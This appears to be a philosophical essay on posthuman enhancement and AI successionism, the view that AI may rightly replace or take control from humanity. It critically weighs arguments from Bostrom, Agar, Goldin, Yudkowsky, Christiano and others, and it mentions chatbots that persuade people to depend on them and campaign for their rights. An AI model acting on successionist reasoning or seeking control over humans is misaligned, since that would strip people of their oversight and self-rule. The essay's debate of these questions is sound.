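A posthuman doesn't have to live for ever. Bostrom defends the capacity for a long and healthy life, which he notes is compatible with being able to die at any age one chooses. A woman who became as bored as Elina was at 342 could choose to die, as Elina did, and might still have had 250 more good years than people with ordinary lifespans.

The second half of the dilemma is more serious for Bostrom. He agrees that a very long life would become static or repetitive without continued mental growth, so he has to explain why a person should want a future in which she has outgrown most of what she now cares about.

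### Agar's line between moderate and radical

The philosopher Nicholas Agar shares this concern. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he supports moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. Moderate enhancement might let an ordinary runner keep up with Usain Bolt, while radical enhancement might let her keep up with a cheetah.

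Agar thinks people should judge enhancements by human standards, and not just by how much they increase a capacity. His main objection to radical enhancement is that it would change the standards themselves. He calls a change transformative if it warrants a significant change in how a person evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. His example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which alien "pod people" replace the inhabitants of a town. Pod people can do many things humans can't, but they care about such different things that nobody could reasonably want to become one. A radically enhanced woman might similarly look back on her marriage and her life's work as trivial. She would probably be glad to have changed, but Agar doesn't think this gives her any reason to change in the first place.

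Agar also predicts that people who do not age will become terrified of dying. They would have more to lose. With a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000, an ageless person can expect to live about 2,000 more years, so a fatal car crash would take 40 times as many years from her as from someone with 50 years left. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, has admitted that he is afraid of driving. Blackford considers the prediction speculative, and his doubts get some support from the fact that people of 20 are usually more reckless than people of 70, despite having far more to lose. If Agar is right, ageless people would need more courage than we do, which is the opposite of what Nussbaum's argument suggests.

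Blackford's more basic reply is that humans do not necessarily value remaining human or keeping their present values. People often make choices that will change what they care about, such as joining the army, becoming a parent or learning to love classical music. He concedes that radical enhancement differs in an important way, because nobody has yet undergone it, whereas someone thinking of becoming a doctor can talk to doctors. He compares the choice to setting off on an open-ended and risky adventure, and concludes that people should reach radical enhancement only through a series of moderate steps, with time to reassess after each one.

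### Growing up

Consider a six-year-old girl who cares most about plastic dinosaurs and intends to live with her parents for ever. In 20 years she will have given the dinosaurs away and will be living with someone she hasn't met yet. She can't understand romantic love, and would probably find a description of it disgusting. Her values will be replaced almost completely, yet nearly everyone thinks growing up will be good for her.

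Bostrom relies heavily on a comparison between becoming posthuman and growing up. Joe Bloggs could not become Joseph Haydn and still be Bloggs, because he would have to lose all of his memories, goals and personality. But an adult could keep more of herself in becoming posthuman than a baby keeps in becoming an adult. Bostrom thinks she would most clearly remain the same person if the change were gradual and freely chosen, added to her abilities without removing any, and left her with her memories and many of her old friends. Walter Glannon argued that a life of more than 200 years would be undesirable because its later stages would share too few memories and plans with the earlier ones. Bostrom replies that, by the same reasoning, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up.

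The example shows that replacing someone's values is not always bad for her. It doesn't show that such a change is usually good, because becoming a pod person also produces a contented later self whose values differ from the earlier self's. Bostrom and Agar both need a way to distinguish the two cases.

Agar answers that children know they will outgrow their toys and welcome it, so the change comes from within their own values. Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, doubts that whether someone welcomes a change in advance is a reliable test. An atheist might dread a religious conversion that she will later regard as the best thing that happened to her. A boy who hates practising scales would not welcome the musical taste that practising will give him. The test also fails for a Peter Pan who dreads growing up, since having the mind of a six-year-old at 40 would surely still be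 bad for him. Agar says that we rightly put adult interests ahead of childish ones, but Goldin asks what makes an interest adult, given that some adults never outgrow childish interests. He thinks that we can answer this only with an account of human nature.

An Aristotelian can say that growing up is good for a human being because adulthood belongs to the human way of living. Becoming posthuman does not, so it would be no more of an improvement for a human being than turning into a rhododendron would be for a clover. Bostrom replies that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about and not only on their function. A woman has a reason to sleep because she is human, but this gives her no reason to refuse a change that would end her need for sleep. He adds that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. An Aristotelian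 can agree, because such creatures would have a different way of living, but deny that anything follows about ours.

Growing up also differs from becoming a pod person in a way that doesn't depend on what is normal for a species. The adult can remember why the dinosaurs mattered, and can usually explain what she found in friendship or work that she couldn't have found in them. Pod people can't give a similar account of losing love. This is a reason to prefer changes that leave people able to understand and judge what they have given up, which fits Bostrom's conditions and Blackford's advice to go slowly.

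Even so, a healthy adult has less reason to risk becoming posthuman than a child has to risk growing up. The child has no good alternative, since her friends will grow up whether she does or not, and the people who encourage her have grown up themselves. The adult already has a life that may be going well, and nobody can tell her from experience what being posthuman is like.

### A list of human capabilities

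Goldin wants firmer limits than this. He calls himself a kind of bioconservative, someone who opposes remaking human nature, but he is unhappy with how others have defended that position. Hans Jonas suggested people could discover what is essential to humanity by imagining altered descendants and noticing when they felt revulsion. Leon Kass relied on repugnance more generally. Nussbaum objected that disgust is a poor guide, and Goldin agrees, noting that many people once felt disgust at marriages between black and white people.

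Goldin turns instead to Nussbaum's own theory of justice, which judges a society by whether its members can exercise certain basic capabilities. Her list includes being able to live a life of normal length, to think and imagine, to love and grieve, to play, and to plan one's own life. The list rests on what people in many cultures and periods have valued, so it depends less on one person's gut reactions. Goldin argues that the theory would rule out merging people into a single "hive mind", because they could no longer choose their own thoughts and projects. It would also rule out drugs that made people immune to every unpleasant emotion, and perhaps genetically engineered super-athletes, if they would destroy sport. It would allow artificial limbs, as well as brain implants for people who have lost their speech.

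Blackford had used the same list 22 years earlier to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that if a flourishing life consists in exercising one's capabilities, people with greater capabilities can flourish by exercising those, provided they have projects that challenge them. He and Goldin can both appeal to the list because it sets out what a good human life must not lack. It is therefore a good reason to refuse the hive mind, which takes something away, but a poor reason to refuse a better memory or a longer life, which may take nothing away. Nussbaum has called prolonging life "a very good thing". Goldin is intuitively against indefinite life extension and suggests that facing death gracefully may itself be a basic capability, but he says the matter needs further thought.

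Goldin also raises a problem for his own proposal. The list records what people have valued up to now. If people connected their brains to computers a little more closely in each generation, they might gradually stop caring about making their own choices, and a new survey would produce a new list. The members of a hive mind might even consider themselves human. Goldin asks what could prevent this and writes, "I am afraid that I have no answer."

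Bostrom has the same difficulty. Vaccari observes that the case for choosing to become posthuman assumes people who can weigh reasons and decide for themselves, so its defenders must want that ability to survive every other change. Goldin and Bostrom therefore agree that enhancement should preserve at least this ability. That rules out the hive mind at the end of the process, but it helps less in deciding which small steps to refuse. Someone who lets an implant plan her meals, then her holidays, and eventually her career may never notice a point at which she stopped running her own life.

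## The value of futures without human beings

Successionists think AI should, or at least may rightly, replace human beings as the ones who run or inhabit the future. Some expect the best things about humanity to continue in other minds, and others expect those minds to have something better. A person who becomes posthuman gradually can ask at each step whether the change is good for her. But the future successionists hope for may contain nobody who was ever human, so they can't defend it by listing what present people would gain.

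### Heirs and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes his explanation that such machines did not alarm him much because they would be "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, also compares AIs to children. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a press article, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the reporter asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA.

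Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that at a party in 2015, Larry Page, a founder of Google, called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says in the same article that few people hold such views, but they have a great deal of influence.

Daniel Faggella, who hopes that life's capacities will keep growing far beyond humanity, has done the most to organise the movement. He invited researchers and philosophers to a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he believes the moral aim of advanced AI is to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

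The comparison with children has some appeal, but it is a better argument for letting conscious machines live freely than for letting human beings disappear. Most parents hope that their children will outlive them, and few want to control them for ever. But parents already know that a child can enjoy things and suffer, and nobody has comparable knowledge about machines. Parents also don't expect their child to get rid of everyone else's children.

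Under Faggella's definition, a successor's worth depends on whether "you" would gladly prefer it, which raises the question Lewis asked about who "we" are. If Faggella would be glad to hand over the future and most other people would not, it is unclear under the definition whether the successor is worthy.

Some people want a future without biological humans but reject AI successionism. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the label obscures this group. The journalist Sigal Samuel, whom Torres quotes, defines AI successionists as people who consider AI "our rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. Torres replies that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to replace our species but insist that these posthumans be transformed human beings, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers.

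If uploading works, someone who uploads may still be alive afterwards, and Bostrom's argument that becoming posthuman could be good for her still applies. It doesn't apply to someone whom a machine merely replaces. Uploading and replacement may still look equally threatening to a woman who wants to remain biological and have biological grandchildren.

It is not always clear whether someone who welcomes a future of superintelligence also wants it to replace humanity. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity. It could also mean only that humanity should be proud of having started something so large.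 The comparison implies that humans would have little to do once superintelligence is running, but not that they should be removed.

### Giving up control and giving up existence

Critics of successionism distinguish two versions of it. Control successionists think AI, not human beings, should make the decisions that shape the future. Experiential successionists think a universe in which only AIs had experiences could be at least as good as one with people in it.

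Humans could lose control to AIs without being replaced by them, or be replaced without first losing control. AIs could rule over ten billion contented humans, or humans could stay in charge and choose to have no descendants except machines. In the same way, an elderly couple can let their son manage all their affairs and still live happily in their own house, while another couple might manage everything themselves until the end and leave their house to strangers.

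Some forms of the first view are mild. For example, if AIs turned out to be much harder to bribe than officials, people might reasonably let them run a tax office. The strong form is that human beings shouldn't even choose how to live their own lives.

Many people who expect AI to take control don't welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he feared this one less than everyone dying. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, who both work in AI, oppose a handover. But the only better alternative Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

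Someone can therefore expect a handover, or even plan for one, without believing anything unusual about value. Under a benevolent ruler, people would lose the ability to run their own lives, which Goldin and Bostrom both want them to keep through every enhancement. A simple hedonist would not count this as a loss if everyone enjoyed life more. Most other people would count it as a loss, though they might accept it to avoid something worse. Experiential successionism is the view that conflicts with the claim that goods need a human setting.

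### The plastic forest

One argument against experiential successionism starts with a story. A woman walking in the woods is enjoying the trees when a stranger offers to replace them with greener plastic ones, and the birds with drones that sing more. She says that she likes real trees. He asks what she likes about them, and for every feature she mentions, he promises a plastic tree that has more of it. When she still refuses, he accuses her of depriving future generations of a much more forest-like forest.

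But she can't list everything she likes. Suppose that 100 features of the forest each add 1 to its value for her, and she can name 20 of them. The stranger doubles those 20 and leaves out the other 80. The value of the listed features rises from 20 to 40, but the forest's total value for her falls from 100 to 40. Critics think successionists do something similar with love and happiness when they pick out the features they can describe, increase them and drop everything else.

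A successionist can reply that plastic trees are just a poor way to improve a forest. Most American forests are much poorer than they were 500 years ago. Loggers have cut 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, and a fungus has nearly eliminated the American chestnut in the East. Somebody could bring these trees back and, with advanced technology, could also remove the mosquitoes and add peaches, walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and natural handholds for climbing. The designer would not have maximised anything, and many people would love this forest.

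By the same reasoning, successors don't have to maximise anything either. Someone might get to know an AI over many years, find it kinder, wiser and more poetic than herself, and be happy for it to carry on after her in place of children. She would be judging it by the standards she uses for people.

This reply refutes the claim that nothing artificial could be an improvement. But most of the changes to the forest benefit people, who can use the handholds and would no longer be bitten by mosquitoes. If nobody walked there again, much of the reason to prefer the new forest would be gone. The example therefore shows how to improve the surroundings of human life, but it leaves open whether a world without human life would be better. Supporters of the new forest would also keep some ordinary forests for variety, whereas replacing humanity would leave no ordinary people.

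### Measures pushed to the limit

Some people in the technology industry think a single quantity makes anything valuable, rather than a list of features. They often suggest complexity, because brains, societies and symphonies are all complex.

Scientists usually measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. A computer file of *King Lear* contains many patterns, such as repeated names and common words, so a program can store it in less than half the space. A record of coin tosses normally has no such patterns. For any given length, fewer than one in a thousand possible sequences of heads and tails can be shortened by more than 10 bits, because there are too few programs that short to produce more of them. A record of coin tosses is therefore more than twice as complex as a play of the same length, and a person who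 wanted to maximise complexity would choose the coin tosses over the play.

Entropy is no better as a measure, since it is highest when matter has spread out into a uniform gas. Its opposite, negative entropy, is highest when everything is perfectly ordered and motionless at absolute zero. A successionist could instead use logical depth, a measure proposed by the physicist Charles Bennett, which is roughly how long a computer takes to produce something from its shortest description. Coin tosses and a blank page both score low on it, and a living cell presumably scores high, but so does the result of any extremely long calculation, however pointless.

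Critics suspect that "intelligence" seems to escape this problem only because nobody has defined it precisely. Legg and Hutter did define it, but their measure can give nearly the highest score to an agent that does nothing.

The influential pseudonymous writer Beff Jezos has appealed to physics for a different reason. Kulveit quotes his claim that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy, and that people should help this process along. Even if the universe does favour such futures, it doesn't follow that they are good, since a forest fire also converts stored energy to entropy, and does so much faster than the living forest did.

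Absurd results of this kind are a strong objection to any view on which only one simple quantity matters, but a much weaker one to the view that complexity is one good thing among many, or that it usually accompanies good things. Faggella's admirers say he never proposed a quantity to maximise.

### What ordinary experience can support

The critics who tell the story of the forest also think that people learn what is valuable from ordinary experiences, such as being with their children or seeing something beautiful, and that any theory which treats these experiences as unimportant is no longer supported by its own evidence. A mathematician moved by a proof, for example, has evidence that something good is happening in her mind as she looks at it, but not that the proof would be valuable in a universe with no one to look at it.

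This resembles Moore's later view that everything good in itself involves consciousness. It is a good reason to doubt the value of a universe of unconscious machines, but a much weaker reason to doubt the value of a universe of conscious ones. Evidence from human lives can support conclusions about other lives, just as experiments with falling weights in Italy supported conclusions about the Moon. For example, people learned from their own pain that pain is bad, and then reasonably concluded that it is bad for dogs too.

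Some critics add that people don't need a theory of value to refuse replacement, or proof that they are the best possible use of their atoms. Williams took a similar view of the well-meaning aliens. The obvious reply is that AI developers, or the AIs themselves, could claim the same right to pursue whatever they happen to want.

People can consistently defend what they have and deny that machines may seize it, because a claim to keep something is somewhat stronger than a claim to take it. A householder may refuse to sell her garden to a better gardener, for example, but the gardener may not take it from her. This principle wouldn't protect people from gradual loss, though. A family can legally sell its land to richer neighbours one field at a time until it has none left.

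People also disagree about which future beings count as "us". Critics of successionism usually include human beings 10,000 years from now but not AIs. Some successionists feel no closer to those humans than to machines, because they expect the values of both to be very unlike their own. If they are right about the values, only biological descent distinguishes the two, and not everyone cares about descent.

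### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true and asks why people come to believe it. He suggests that AI puts its builders in an uncomfortable position. They know the arguments that very powerful AI could end badly, yet they work to bring it about, and almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. They may also be sad that machines will outdo them at everything they are proud of, and afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. An idea that makes them heroes, puts them on the winning side and promises a good future would relieve all of this.

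He thinks successionism combines ideas that people have often repeated to each other: that humans are cruel apes, that progress can't be stopped, and that excluding others from moral concern is bigotry. He also expects AI systems to spread softer versions of successionism, because chatbots that seem conscious and in need of protection are good at getting help from people.

In a comment published with the essay, a reader objects that one could write much the same essay about the fear of AI, and that it is bad form to explain why opponents believe something before answering their arguments. Both criticisms are fair. A belief that comforts someone may still be true. But if Kulveit is even partly right, the popularity of successionism among AI developers is weak evidence for it, since many of them would be drawn to it even if it were false. Successionists can make the same argument about most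 people's confidence that humanity should continue, because natural selection would have favoured that belief whether or not it was correct.

Kulveit argues against the view itself in an appendix. He notes that its defenders often argue that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then treat this as support for the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good. He thinks individuals and societies could become far wiser than they are now, so a decision to hand over the future should wait at least until then. He also argues that replacing humanity would likely take force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the world.

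The last of these arguments doesn't depend on any theory of value. Even if a universe of AIs would be better, nobody clearly has the right to bring it about against the wishes of nearly everyone alive. Similarly, a thief who gives a painting to a museum may let more people enjoy it, but he had no right to give it away.

### How much a small mistake would cost

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shaped it inherited human values in detail. He thought the absence of boredom alone could ruin everything. A powerful mind that shared nearly all other human values but didn't mind repetition would find the best single experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might care about having the right feelings but not about what they are feelings of, and spend eternity feeling as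 if it had just made a great discovery. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one value is essential in this way, though not that every value is.

Some accelerationists doubt that any superintelligence would behave like this. In Shapira's debate *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, a guest who calls himself Lumpenspace agrees that a universe of paperclips would have no value, but says it will never happen because it would be boring. This assumes that the machine would find it boring, which Yudkowsky doubts. Lumpenspace also says that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would think. If so, it is hard to see how he can be sure a superintelligence will share the human dislike of repetition.

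William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop a related idea in "No Easy Eutopia" (2025). They suggest that a future's value may depend on many factors that multiply together, so that a serious failure in one can spoil all the rest. The factors might include how much freedom people have, how they treat digital minds and what they do with the resources of other galaxies. Suppose that there are ten factors, each with a score from 0 to 1, and that a future scores 0.8 on all of them. Its average is 0.8, but its value is

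0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent of the best possible. To achieve even half of the best possible value, a future that did equally well on every factor would have to score more than 0.93 on each. A future that scored 1 on nine factors and 0 on the last would be worth nothing.

Multiplication is plausible for some pairs of goods, such as the pleasure and understanding that Protarchus wanted to combine, but less plausible for others. Most people would think that a civilisation with wonderful friendships and science but no music had lost something, but not nearly everything.

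The result also depends on how finely the factors are divided. Grouping the same ten factors into five broader ones, each still scored at 0.8, would give 0.33 instead of 0.11. Negative scores are also a problem, because two terrible factors would multiply to give a good result.

The chance of a good future depends even more on whether the factors vary independently. If each of the ten scores is independently and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that their product exceeds one half is about 4 in a billion. If all ten scores are always the same, because a single cause such as the wisdom of those in charge determines them, the chance is nearly 7 in 100. Real futures presumably lie between these extremes. People who care about getting things right can also improve several factors at once, which makes good outcomes more likely than either calculation suggests.

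The two fragility arguments have different implications. Yudkowsky says that a future without human values would contain almost nothing of worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare futures with the best one people could achieve. If the best is worth 10³⁰, a future with 11 per cent of that value is worth about 10²⁹, still far better than the world has been so far.

Neither argument makes a future's value depend on human bodies. By Yudkowsky's standard, a society of machines that inherited human values in full would do well, and a purely human society could do badly if it lost its love of variety. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, human survival likewise does not guarantee a good future. MacAskill emphasised the character of AI systems as well as the need to avoid disaster when he discussed how to steer towards a good future with Robert Wiblin in February 2026.

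In a series of essays published in 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the risks from AI very seriously, pointed out that the fragility argument also applies among human beings, whose values aren't identical either. If a slight difference in values becomes enormous once a powerful mind optimises for it, then a future designed by one's neighbour might also be nearly worthless by one's own standards. Most people don't believe this. They may think that people's values would agree after enough reflection, or that a decent future can leave room for several sets of values. Either answer could apply to some nonhuman minds as well, but both are riskier to rely on there because the values may differ much more.

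### Unaligned minds that might be worth having

Paul Christiano is a leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. His essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018) gives two reasons why it might be good if AIs spread through the universe and achieved their goals. Their preferences might be the same as ours, or they might flourish on their own terms and we might be happy for them.

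He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. He guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover roughly 25 per cent of the value that people lose by failing to align them. He thought further reflection could move this figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

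Being a good successor is different from deserving good treatment. A cruel man's pain matters, for example, but that is no reason to give him power. Christiano worried that people would confuse the two and give an AI control out of sympathy. This worry has become more practical. Kulveit points out that some versions of ChatGPT had already persuaded people to depend on them emotionally and campaign for their rights, though these models showed no sign of understanding ethics especially well.

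Christiano suggested that people might look for good successors among minds that had developed somewhat as humans did. If he learned that a distant galaxy belonged to a species that had evolved there, he wouldn't assume that the galaxy was wasted. People might therefore have more reason for hope about a simulated civilisation that had evolved social life than about a machine trained to do office work. This is plausible, but one can also imagine evolution producing values that most people would find dismal, as in the example of the hives that love sameness.

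Carlsmith is more interested in how people should approach such minds before knowing what they are like. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved wild bears and lived among them in Alaska for 13 summers, until one killed and ate him in 2003. Treadwell mistook the bears for friends, but it would also be a mistake to see a bear only as a danger. Carlsmith wants people to meet artificial minds with some gentleness and curiosity, while remembering that being gentle towards them doesn't make them safe.

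Someone can share Carlsmith's attitude and still think humanity should keep control for now. The attitude is harder to combine with the belief that anything unlike us must be worthless, since someone who already believed that would have no reason to look for value there.

*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers more concrete tests. According to the essay, AIs would be more acceptable as successors if they were conscious, if they were clearly separate individuals, and if they had art, philosophy and curiosity. It notes that some of these traits would arise from almost any goal, since even a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics. Music might not, because it may depend on peculiarities of human evolution. Separate individuals aren't guaranteed either, since millions of copies of one AI working together may be more like a single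 mind than a nation.

These tests fit the accounts of value that require a community, such as MacIntyre's and Taylor's. A test for curiosity should also cover what the curiosity is for, because a paperclip machine that stopped studying physics once it had enough paperclips would not have valued physics for its own sake.

### What people say about a world without humans

There is little evidence about how people outside philosophy and the AI industry would judge these futures. In the closest study, published in 2019 and concerned with human extinction, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

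Only about 23 per cent chose the second, which suggests that most people were thinking mainly of the individuals who would die. About 77 per cent chose it when told that survivors would build a future better than today's in every way. So people seem to care about the loss of a future, but how much depends greatly on how good they expect it to be. The study didn't ask whether a good future without humans would make up for the loss. A survey that did would have to describe the successors carefully, because people could take "AI replaces humanity" to mean anything from machines that make paperclips to a city of artificial poets.

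### Three futures

The accounts of value differ most clearly when applied to particular cases, such as three possible futures without human beings. In the first, highly intelligent machines fill the galaxy, but none is conscious. In the second, there is only hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In the third, the inhabitants are conscious, have separate lives and lasting friendships, and practise arts that no human being invented.

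| Account of value | Intelligence without consciousness | Hedonium | Conscious nonhuman persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hedonism | Worthless | The best use of resources | Good, but with less pleasure than hedonium |
| Moore on parts and wholes | Little or no value | Little or no value in each pleasure, though a little could add up | Very good |
| Pleasure and knowledge are good only within a life | Worthless | Worthless | Good, unless the life has to be human |
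| Foot and Thompson on life-forms | The machines may be sound or defective if they count as alive | Probably no way of living to judge it by | Good by the standards of their own way of living |
| Korsgaard on tethered value | Nothing is good for anyone | Good for someone only if there is a self to feel it | Good for each of them, with no total to compare |
| MacIntyre and Raz on practices | Nobody appreciates anything | No internal goods, though Raz allows pleasure some value | Contains internal goods, if nonhumans can have practices |
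| Lewis, on the fixed reading | Depends on what we would value, probably little | People would probably disagree | Probably valuable |
| Land on intelligence | Good if intelligence keeps increasing | Worthless | Good only as far as it increases intelligence |

The table leaves out Williams's view because loyalty to humanity is a reason to resist all three futures if they threaten us, but not a basis for ranking them. It also leaves out realism because realism is compatible with nearly every row.

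The verdicts on the first future assume that nothing matters to an unconscious machine, which isn't certain. A comment on *carl shulman on the moral status of current and future ai* suggests that many AIs will care mainly about the outside world rather than their own inner states, and that it would be wrong to disregard those concerns. Suppose a machine has spent a century protecting a coral reef, and someone destroys the reef for fun. If people's desires can matter even when they never learn whether those desires were fulfilled, ignoring the machine's may seem arbitrary. But a thermostat also acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, and nobody thinks it suffers a loss when a window is open. Someone who wants to count the machine's goals has to explain what it has that the thermostat lacks, and consciousness is the most natural answer.

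The third future does well on almost every account. The main exceptions are Land's view, on which that future's inhabitants have value only for their intelligence, and any view on which only a specifically human life or practice can make things good. Very few of the arguments for a human setting support that restriction. A hedonist prefers hedonium but still considers the third future good.

The first and third futures might look the same from outside. Unconscious machines could write poems, call each other friends and insist that they were enjoying themselves. Nobody knows how to tell whether such machines are conscious, so letting them replace humanity would be a very large risk.

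Suppose a successionist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the machines would be conscious. If they are, their future is worth 200, and if not it is worth 0, while a human future is worth 70. Replacing humanity now has an expected value of 0.6 × 200 = 120, which is more than 70. But suppose she could wait until people understood consciousness, losing 1 per cent of the value of whatever future followed. She would then choose the machines if they were conscious and the human future if they were not, so waiting has an expected value of 0.99 × (0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 70), or about 147. Even by her own figures, it would be better to wait, as long as waiting is possible and people can expect to find out whether the machines are conscious.
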